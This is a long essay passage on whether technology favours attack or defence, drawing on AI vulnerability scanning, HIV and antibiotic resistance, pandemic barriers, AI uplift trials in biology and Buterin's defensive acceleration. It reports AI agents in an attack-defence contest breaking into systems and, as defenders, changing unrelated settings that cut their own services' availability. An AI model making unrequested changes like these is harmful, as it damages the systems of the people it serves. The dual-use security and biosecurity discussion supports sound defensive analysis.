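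Report quality varies greatly between projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, the curl project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. The wolfSSL cryptography project found only two false reports among 74, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). The same article quotes Stenberg crediting the scanner with finding one of the most serious curl flaws in years. A discovery like that may justify reviewing dozens of bad reports, but someone still has to do the reviewing.

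In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends its findings straight to maintainers who sign up, without a human checking them first. Each report includes a way to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, a suggested patch. This avoids Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by leaving the checking to the maintainers. Help Net Security says the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it may do least for the projects with the longest backlogs. Curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. That saves its maintainers time but reveals those flaws to attackers before anyone has fixed them.

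Repairs go much faster when the people who find the flaws also own the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws it found in Firefox 150. Companies scanning their own software with an Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to their not having to go through volunteers. Careful checking may also help. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project, says its staff verified each of the 120 flaws it reported and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and self-reported, and checking every flaw would be much harder at Anthropic's scale.

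### Fixing a flaw without breaking the software

A patch that fixes a flaw but breaks the software may be worse than no patch. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI agents could attack and defend when they had to keep services running. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team used one agent to defend its own computer and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Matches lasted fifteen minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

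| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Defence looks about twice as successful as attack if any patch counts as a successful defence, and the difference is statistically significant. The difference disappears if the defender must also keep its services available. Balassone and colleagues take these results as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers.

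The results are compatible with near parity, but also with a sizeable advantage for either side. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the rates of breaking in and of patching without downtime runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The rates also measure different things, since a team that patches nothing is still unharmed if its opponent fails to get in.

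In the match-by-match results, 18 of the 46 computers stayed fully available and had no intruder, opponents broke into 13, and the other 15 lost some availability without any intrusion. At least some of that lost availability came from the defending agents, which often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. A defender that installs AI-written patches without testing them might therefore be harmed more by its own agent than by the attacker's.

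The contest was also unusual in ways that helped both sides. Defending agents had full control of their computers from the start, while attacking agents knew only an address. Attackers had no time for long attacks, and defenders had no old systems or slow approval procedures. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Stronger models may have changed the balance since, but the study can't show which way.

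### Organisations that patch late

Outside the contest, many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate about whether AI favours attack or defence therefore overlooks most companies. They call a company "trailing-edge" if it depends on old software, has too few security staff and is slow to install patches. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

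Two attacks from 2017 show the danger of leaving available patches uninstalled. WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. In the other attack, hackers stole the records of about 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company. Its staff had started installing the relevant patch at once and thought they had finished within days, but they missed one old application. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's equipment, but Equifax had adopted neither.

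AI gives such companies less time to patch. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits (ways of using the flaws in an attack) within hours. Each exploit cost about $2,000, which an attacker could spread over many small companies, because one exploit can work against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. A business that meets a two-week patching target would still be exposed for most of those two weeks.

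Patching immediately also has risks. An update can break a system the company depends on, and attackers can tamper with updates. The Atlantic Council describes malicious packages that copied themselves through open-source software registries in September 2025 and again in June 2026. Companies that install every update within minutes may be the first to install a malicious one. A short delay for testing is therefore reasonable, but Equifax's delay was not for testing.

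Some trailing-edge companies can get better protection without becoming experts. Murphy and Stone accept that companies benefit from Apple's and Google's security spending when they use those firms' devices or servers. But many also run their own software, which nobody else will patch. Patching also blocks only some of the ways attackers get in. A 2025 Verizon report, cited in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), found that one in five incidents, excluding errors and misuse, began with an exploited flaw.

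### Scarce attackers as a hidden protection

Murphy and Stone think most vulnerable companies have escaped serious harm mainly because there have been far fewer skilled attackers than companies to attack. An attack took human work at nearly every step, from choosing a target to moving through its network. People with the right skills could often earn a good living legally, and some of those who chose crime went to prison. Most companies were therefore not worth an attacker's time, and their leaders could reasonably decide to spend little on security.

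This protection disappears if AI can do the work. A company that half of all attackers could breach, but that is attacked only once every fifty years on average, has about a 1% risk of a breach each year. If attacks become a hundred times as common, it can expect two attacks a year, and its annual risk rises to about 63%, even though neither the company nor its software has changed. It would have to stop 99.5% of attacks to get back to 1%. Its earlier good record didn't show that its defences worked, because it was rarely attacked.

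Murphy and Stone expect AI to increase the number of attacks in three ways. It can carry out attacks with little supervision and guide people who lack technical training. It may also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on human habits, such as reusing the same tools or working at certain hours. Deterrence weakens if fewer attackers expect to be caught.

The evidence that skilled labour has been the limit on attacks is suggestive but indirect. Murphy and Stone cite research finding that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers stayed useful for only about three years. They also point to a ransomware group that advertised jobs with demanding skill requirements. This shows that skilled people were hard to find, but other things may have limited attacks too, such as attackers holding back to avoid provoking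 governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do.

The difficulty of getting paid may also limit attackers. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers but collected only about $250,000 in ransoms, roughly a dollar per computer. AI may make breaking in much cheaper without making it equally cheap to turn a break-in into money. If so, the number of profitable attacks would rise by less than the fall in the cost of breaking in suggests. Attackers who want to cause disruption or steal secrets don't face this limit.

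### The transition

Software could eventually become very secure but go through a dangerous period first. In the ten-flaw example, attackers end up with no zero-days when both sides find everything, but they have 2.5 at an earlier point. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to let developers catch flaws before they release their code. It also warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. In an April guide, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that attackers would gain disproportionately from the change, according to IT Brew. That warning is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that defence eventually benefits. The length of the dangerous period and the amount of damage attackers will do in it remain in dispute.

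A head start for defenders could make the transition much safer, but finding flaws early helps very little until they are fixed. If the defender has found and fixed eight of ten flaws by the time the attacker has found three, the attacker can expect to have only 0.6 zero-days. This is the rationale for letting defenders use Mythos first. But if the defender has found eight flaws and fixed only one, close to the 12% fix rate for open-source reports, the attacker can expect to use 2.7 of its three.

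How long the head start lasts depends partly on whether Schneier is right about Mythos. If other models find flaws as well as Mythos does, attackers may already have what they need, and restricting access to one model delays them little. Anthropic said in May that other companies would soon develop equally capable models.

VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The count is only weak evidence about the transition as a whole, because it leaves out flaws that are still secret and any that attackers found for themselves. Some of the 442 may also have gone unexploited because people patched them in time, which was Project Glasswing's aim.

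More money for defenders would help most if it went to repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from Anthropic, announces $35 million in credits for using Claude on open-source security, after $4 million in direct donations. Credits can pay for an AI system to check reports and draft patches, but they can't pay the maintainer who has to decide whether a patch is safe. If that decision is holding up repairs, a smaller sum spent on maintainers' wages might secure more software.

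Defenders can also make flaws unreachable without finding them. Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for unnecessary exposure, such as features that are on by default but few people need. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the search found almost 500 problems. One was in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. After Anthropic reported it, OpenSSH's developers put about a fifth of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in.

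This lowers N in the zero-day model. If a fifth of the flaws become unreachable, the attacker loses on average a fifth of its zero-days, including those it is already using, and the defender doesn't need to know what they were. Maintainers also get fewer urgent reports. But the protection comes in an update, so a company still running an old version of OpenSSH doesn't get it.

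## Defences against disease: specific remedies and general barriers

A patch closes one flaw, whereas putting code out of attackers' reach also protects against flaws that nobody has found. Defences against disease differ in the same way. An antibiotic or a vaccine works against particular germs, which may evolve resistance to it. Clean water, filtered air and good masks also protect against germs that nobody has identified, and a mutation that defeats a drug doesn't help a germ get through a filter.

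### Antibiotic resistance

Germs adapt through chance mutations, without planning. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million carries a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. About ten resistant bacteria are then present before the patient takes the first pill. The drug kills the rest, which leaves those ten to multiply without competition unless the immune system destroys them. An infection of a million bacteria has only about a 1% chance of containing any resistant bacteria. But doctors treat many millions of infections, and a resistant strain that arises in one patient can spread to others.

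*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drug resistance in MRSA, a staph infection common in hospitals, caused 57,200 deaths in 1990 and 130,000 in 2021. Deaths from resistance to carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors often save for infections that resist other drugs, rose from 127,000 to 216,000 in the large group called Gram-negative bacteria. The world's population grew by about half over the same period, so deaths per person rose by about 50% for MRSA and 15% for carbapenem resistance.

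Recorded US cases of *Candida auris*, a fungus that resists most antifungal drugs, rose from 48 in 2016 to 6,304 in 2024, according to HealthDay's *CDC Names The 4 Most Dangerous Superbugs In The U.S* (2026). Gonorrhoea now resists nearly every antibiotic. Sabiiti (2026) reports in *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* that regulators have recently approved two new drugs for it, the first new oral treatments in decades. The large drug companies covered in that report had 60 antibiotic projects in 2026, down from 92 in 2021, so the defenders' response is likely to stay slow.

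Estimates of the death toll from resistance depend on the comparison. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that if every resistant infection in 2021 had been treatable with the usual drugs, about 1.14 million fewer people would have died, and if none of those infections had happened, 4.71 million fewer. They forecast that the first number will reach 1.91 million in 2050. The World Health Organization still used their forecast in November 2026, when it warned of 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed infections worldwide was resistant (WHO, 2025).

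American health officials estimated in October 2026 that drug-resistant germs cause 50,800 deaths a year in the United States. That total includes 11,339 from *C. diff*, which is not usually drug-resistant but spreads more easily when people take antibiotics. The officials warn against comparing the total with totals in earlier reports, according to Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million*.

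Prevention has held up much better than treatment. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five, while they rose by over 80% among people aged 70 and above. La Nouvelle Tribune credits the fall to vaccination and infection prevention. A child who never catches pneumonia doesn't need the antibiotic, so it makes no difference whether the bacteria would have resisted it. (The rise among older people partly reflects how many more of them there are.)

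Naghavi and colleagues also estimate that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria could prevent 11.1 million deaths by 2050, while better hospital care and wider access to suitable antibiotics could prevent 92 million. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the larger figure exceeds the 39 million deaths they expect resistance to cause directly, so it must include many deaths that resistance doesn't directly cause.

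### Three drugs against HIV

When doctors began treating HIV with single drugs, the virus became resistant in nearly all patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks. Combinations of three drugs, introduced in 1995, turned the infection into a manageable disease for most people who could get them. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* explains the expected benefit. Each drug alone is strong enough to make the virus decline, so a virus that becomes resistant to one still can't spread while the other two are present.

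The size of this advantage follows from figures in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*. Each time HIV infects a cell, it copies its genome with about 3 errors per 100,000 bases (the letters of the genetic code). About two-thirds of the errors replace one base with another. Any base can change into three others, so if all three are equally likely, the chance of one particular change is

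μ = (2/3 × 3 × 10⁻⁵) / 3 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in 150,000. In a patient with a long-standing untreated infection, the virus infects about 10⁸ cells a day. If k particular changes must happen in the same copying, and they happen independently, the expected number of times per day is

10⁸ × μᵏ

| Changes needed at once | Expected number per day in one patient | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 670 | about two minutes |
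| 2 | 0.004 | about seven months |
| 3 | 0.00000003 | about 90,000 years |

A drug will fail if one mutation is enough for resistance, because some of the virus is already resistant before treatment starts. Three drugs used one after another would do little better, because the virus could become resistant to each in turn. They need to be present together, so that the other two still suppress virus that is resistant to one.

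The virus does better in practice than the last row of the table suggests, because it doesn't need to acquire all the mutations at once. A virus with one resistance mutation can survive in an untreated patient and later acquire another. Under cautious assumptions, the model in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* estimates that viruses with one, two and three such mutations occur at frequencies of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion soon after infection. Under less cautious assumptions, viruses with three are usually absent. Drugs also reach some tissues better than others, and where only one drug gets through, one mutation is enough for resistance. Some patients on three drugs relapse with a virus that resists all of them, according to *Optimal Antiviral Switching to Minimize Resistance Risk in HIV Therapy*.

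The number of patients matters too. Even by the calculation in the table, ten million untreated patients would together produce a virus with three particular changes once every three or four days. Most of these viruses would die out, because resistant viruses usually reproduce less well when no drug is present.

More generally, each additional independent change that the defender can force the attacker to make offsets a 1/μ-fold increase in attempts, or 150,000-fold for HIV. As with layered defences, this advantage disappears when one change defeats several drugs. Doctors therefore choose HIV drugs that don't share resistance mutations, and check the patient's virus against published lists of resistance mutations before treatment, as *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* describes. Bacteria are harder to control this way because a single mutation can protect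 them from several antibiotics, and some can pass their resistance on to other bacteria.

The rule is weaker against human attackers than against viruses. A virus keeps a change only if it survives with it, but a person can prepare several changes in private and attack when all of them are ready. Each extra change still takes time and skill, but the total effort may grow in proportion to k, the number of changes required, instead of exponentially.

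### Vaccines against a fast outbreak

Esvelt (2022) argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that vaccines and drugs are too slow and too specific to be the main defence against a deliberately caused pandemic. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a new virus's genome, but testing, making and distributing it take far longer. Governments have set a target of 100 days, but the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. For some viruses, a vaccine may not be possible. HIV still has none after four decades of research.

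Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents usually begin in one place, but an attacker could start one pathogen spreading in many places at once. That shortens the time available to respond, but only by 18 days if infections double every three days and the outbreak starts with 64 times as many cases. The larger difficulty is that health officials can't concentrate their staff and supplies on one city, and closing borders does little when the disease is already on both sides.

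Several different pathogens would be harder for vaccine makers to handle than one. Ten pathogens require ten vaccines, each with its own design and trials, and all ten must share the same factories and clinics. Factories that could make a billion doses for one disease in a given period could make an average of a hundred million for each of ten. A respirator that filters out one airborne virus also filters out others, so a good one can protect against many of the ten.

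| Measure | A new pathogen | Several pathogens at once | Limited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Need new designs and trials | Each pathogen needs its own | Production starts after the outbreak |
| Stockpiled drugs | May not work | May work against some | Each course treats one patient |
| Respirators | Work if it spreads through the air | The same ones work against all airborne pathogens | Reusable, but protect only those who have one |
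| Germicidal light and ventilation | Work if it spreads through indoor air | The same equipment works against all such pathogens | Not used up, but protect only equipped rooms |
| Sequencing of all genetic material in sewage or air | Can detect it | The same samples can reveal all of them | Needs laboratories, and stops nothing by itself |

General barriers block only some routes of transmission. Respirators do little against a disease that spreads through food, insects or sex, so an attacker who knows that a country relies on them might look for another route. But against airborne diseases, respirators are harder for a new strain to evade than vaccines are. A few mutations can be enough to escape a vaccine, but they can't easily change the physical properties that a filter relies on to catch particles.

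Esvelt still recommends investing in faster vaccine production and in vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. The general barriers would keep people alive and at work until a specific remedy was ready, and would still protect them if none ever became available.

### What the general barriers would cost

Esvelt's most urgent proposal is protective equipment for the people who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare. He estimates these workers make up about 10% of the American population, or 16.5% on a broader definition. Most would need a powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump pushes filtered air into a mask. The respirator would have to be comfortable enough to wear all day, and it would have to work even if the wearer put it on badly. When he wrote, nobody had developed an affordable model that met his standard.

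The standard is high because even a very small leak can matter. Esvelt calculates that someone in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a respirator in perfect condition would let through one to six of them. That leakage, at most 0.06%, might still infect the wearer, so he suggests adding germicidal lamps inside the device. Wearers can also infect themselves when they take the respirator off.

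He estimates that equipping a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. For the United States, that would be about $15 billion if he means per person equipped, or about $100 billion if he means per resident. Either is a large sum to spend on equipment that may never be used. But governments can buy it before they know which pathogen is coming, which they can't do with a vaccine for an unknown disease.

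Early detection makes every other measure easier. If infections double every three days, a warning one month earlier means about a thousand times fewer cases when the response begins. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, and searching for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. A test designed for a known germ is more sensitive but would miss a new one. Esvelt's method could also reveal an infection like HIV, which can spread for years before people fall ill. He estimated that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic system at major airports worldwide tens of millions.

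His last proposal is far-ultraviolet light, at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills germs in the air and on surfaces but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes. Each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of the germs it reaches. In 2022 an American body of workplace safety experts set the daily limit for skin at 478 millijoules per square centimetre, while the international guideline was 23. Spread over an eight-hour day, the American limit allows enough light to kill 90% of germs every minute or two. Under the international guideline, the same reduction takes 20 to 40 minutes, which is far too slow to protect people sitting together.

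Even the higher limit may be too low for conversation. Esvelt thought lamps would have to deliver about 1 millijoule every second to clean the air between two people as they talk. Over eight hours, that is 60 times the American limit. He suggested lamps that brighten only when someone speaks or coughs, but existing ones couldn't do this. He also expected existing lamps alone to fail against a new disease as contagious as measles. The safety evidence came from a few studies on animals and volunteers. When he wrote, nobody had tested whether the lamps reduced infections among people in real buildings.

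Esvelt hopes employers would pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. By his figures, lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, the lamps cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker each year, so they would have to prevent at least half of the losses from infection to break even. That seems unlikely when people also catch diseases at home and on the bus. Governments would therefore have to subsidise the lamps, or manufacturers would have to make them much cheaper. Esvelt was counting on light-emitting diodes, whose efficiency at these wavelengths still had to improve at least fiftyfold.

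Lamps and better ventilation have a large advantage over respirators because they protect people who take no precautions. Few people might wear a respirator against a disease that seemed mild at first, even if it killed many people years later.

### Whether AI adds capable attackers

Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the laboratory skills to cause a pandemic if someone identified a suitable virus. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet credibly identified one, and he wants governments to stop funding research that looks for them. An attack also requires someone willing to carry it out. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, in line with Bostrom's guess, and skilled people are no more willing than others, the expected number of willing attackers among the 30,000 is 0.03. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, the expected number would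 be 30.

The assumption that skill and willingness are unrelated is doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had a trained virologist in charge of its biological weapons programme. A group that wants such a weapon can recruit experts or train its members, so 0.03 is probably too low. But the calculation shows why it matters so much whether AI can replace training.

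The best experiment on this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Neither group received technical instruction.

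In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference is well within the range of chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on.

The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected far more people to finish when they planned the trial. With so few successes, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The tasks also left out some difficulties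 a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Sceptics of Esvelt's warning often rely on it too, since someone who has read every instruction may still fail in the lab.

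In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Esvelt co-founded, so they are not neutral. But the trial gives their claim some support, because more people than expected succeeded at growing cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

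SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later read the participants' conversations with the AI models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result is out of date. Better advice might still not improve results at the bench, and only another laboratory trial could show whether it does. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

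Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual skill as well. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. But people still built the laboratory, supplied its materials and dealt with breakdowns, and this example doesn't show that a novice could use the laboratory to do something dangerous. So far, there is good evidence that AI gives novices more knowledge, but little evidence that it has made many of them capable of an attack.

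Governments can also limit what capable people can obtain. Esvelt estimates that checking every order of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire. RAND recommends screening as one of several layers, along with restricted access to AI models, detection of misuse, and deterrence (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). If AI made a thousand times as many people capable, a hundredfold cut would still leave ten times as many with access as before. The cut also depends on every supplier taking part, because attackers could order from one that doesn't check.

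## Building protective technology first: the case for defensive acceleration

Air filters and respirators protect people from a new germ only if somebody has installed or bought them before it spreads. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the proposal to speed up protective technologies like these ahead of those that help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and answered critics in *d/acc* (2025). He calls it a rebranding of an older idea, differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. AI companies have also taken it up. According to The Course Correct, a blog that criticises the idea, OpenAI explicitly intends its Rosalind Biodefense project to "advance defensive acceleration in biology".

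### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four areas.

| Area | Threats | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, sewage monitoring, fast open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hackers and thieves | Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones, cryptographic proofs |
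| Information | Scams, misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings in digital wallets |

He thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile defence, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast and radiation. Cyber defence differs from information defence in that reasonable people can agree on who is attacking. Everyone agrees that someone emptying another person's digital wallet is a thief, but people disagree about which posts are misinformation. For information defence, he likes Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on Twitter when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He admits that calling some of these tools defensive is a stretch, because they mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

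### Protection without a protector

Bostrom concluded that a weapon anyone could make would require preventive policing and intensive surveillance. Buterin wants attacks to fail without giving anybody that much power, because the people who hold it may themselves be the danger. They can also be wrong, and as an example he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

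He also thinks easy defence helps free government survive. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its independence partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or to accept a protector who never gives up power. Better defences also remove some of the reasons governments have to coerce people. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

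A few mountainous societies are weak evidence for a general rule, and Buterin gives Swiss political strategy much of the credit. Unlike mountains, filters and secure software also need somebody to pay for and maintain them. Buterin recognises this problem and wants new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone, because private companies own most of the leading projects in his areas and avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models.

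In the 2025 essay he imagines a pandemic that fizzles out in 2042. Filters in most buildings slow the disease, and pocket devices warn people when the virus is in the air. About 60% of people wear a mask when warned and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak is over within two months. If those 60% neither catch the disease nor pass it on, each case infects 40% as many people as it would with filters alone. The outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one person on average, so the filters alone must bring that number below 2.5. If each case would infect ten people without any protection, the filters have to stop more than three-quarters of transmission. They would then reduce transmission more than the masks do, and they also protect people who ignore the warnings.

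### Who attacks, how soon, and who gets the protection

Most defences on Buterin's list don't get used up. Anyone can copy a patch or a vaccine recipe, and a filter still works after stopping a thousand germs, so these defences cope better with many attackers than a stock of interceptors does. The number of attackers still matters if each attempt has a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

Some of the defences also work better against slow or unintelligent attackers than against clever ones. A virus can't study a filter, but a propagandist could learn how Community Notes chooses its corrections and then run accounts on both political sides. So some defences on the list would be hard to get around, while others would need constant updating.

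Buterin's optimism about timing rests partly on past progress against environmental problems. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer came from technology, and people reduced them with better technology and deliberate effort. But those harms built up over years and left almost everyone alive to respond. People might not get a second try at stopping an engineered pandemic, so defences against it would have to be ready beforehand.

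The case for defensive acceleration may depend most on the assumption that nearly everyone gets the protection. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, attackers can hit 50 a year, and a new security system stops every attack on a hospital that has it. If 900 hospitals install it and attackers choose targets at random, the number of successful attacks falls from 50 to five. If attackers can tell which hospitals lack the system, they attack 50 of the remaining 100, and the number doesn't fall. It starts to fall only when coverage passes 95%.

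This makes spreading a defence as important as inventing it. The companies that Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge would be the last to install a better one. Gaps in adoption do less harm with clean air, because each protected building also reduces the risk outside it, whereas a hospital that secures its own computers may send attackers to another hospital.

### If there are only a few years

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect very capable AI soon. They argued that if AI matches human abilities within three years and far exceeds them three years later, there isn't time to build everything on his list. Somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technologies, and his first essay proposed no specific way to do that. In that essay, he also conceded that defensive technology alone didn't solve the problem of superintelligent AI. For that problem, he preferred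 AI tools that work closely with people, and eventually connections between computers and the brain.

Buterin's first stopgap is legal liability. He would hold users responsible for harm they cause with AI, and would consider holding the companies that build or supply it liable too, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it. But a small company may be unable to pay for either good security or the damage, and liability is little use after a disaster that leaves no functioning courts. Buterin himself notes that liability doesn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

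If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a weekly authorisation. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured government or company. But any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, which is a good deal of central control for a philosophy that tries to avoid it.

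Buterin says both measures have holes and can only gain time. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### Defences that help somebody attack

The best objection to defensive acceleration is that a technology has no fixed tendency to help defence. The Course Correct argues this in *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, using imaginary countries. To seize half of Nationplace's territory, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace, so the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. If Countryland wanted all the territory, the balance might be 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everything. If Nationplace attacked instead, it might need to spend only a sixth of what Countryland would spend on defence, a balance of 1:6.

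When either side could attack first, the essay multiplies the two balances, a method it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A product below one means that attack is relatively cheaper than defence for both countries, even though Countryland has a disadvantage in attack. If Countryland builds walls that raise Nationplace's ratio from 1:6 to 1:1, the product rises to 3, which favours defence.

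But the walls also cut Countryland off from Stateground, a third country with a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. Stateground had never used them because the disease would have spread back to its own people. The walls, built to defend against another enemy, now make it safer for Stateground to attack.

This case is contrived, and the essay acknowledges that the walls would do no such harm if plenty of people still crossed them. The multiplication also compares costs without accounting for whether either country wants a war. Missile defence is a more realistic example. Suppose two rivals have 100 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop ten. The shield is of little use against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the other side's missiles, the shield can stop the remaining ten. The rival may therefore see the shield as preparation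 for an attack, and feel pressure to build more missiles or fire first.

Partial progress towards defence may also do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies can then keep the peace. They do worst at an intermediate balance, where deterrence requires large armies and any war is long and destructive. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. A technology that moved states from a large offensive advantage to an intermediate balance would therefore leave them worse off. James Fearon also disputes the conventional view that offensive advantage makes war more likely, arguing in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that changes in military technology and organisation point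 to the reverse.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that even within one conflict, the balance between offence and defence can depend on how much both sides invest. The Course Correct concludes that people worried about catastrophes put too much faith in what it calls "naive defensive acceleration" and too little effort into political institutions and alliances. It still supports defensive work that accounts for who might attack whom.

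Buterin had already conceded that any classification will be imperfect and that a technology may play different roles over different periods, but he thinks a principle can survive unclear cases, as the principle of freedom does. That answers the complaint about labels better than the complaint about destabilising effects. A more effective reply is that many of the defences he proposes are against lone terrorists and criminals, where it is clear who is defending. The Course Correct accepts this for lone bioterrorists. Sharing a defence also helps. If only one country had good masks and vaccines, it could release a germ with less fear for its own people, but the attack would achieve little if its target had them too.

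### Whether the balance ever changes much

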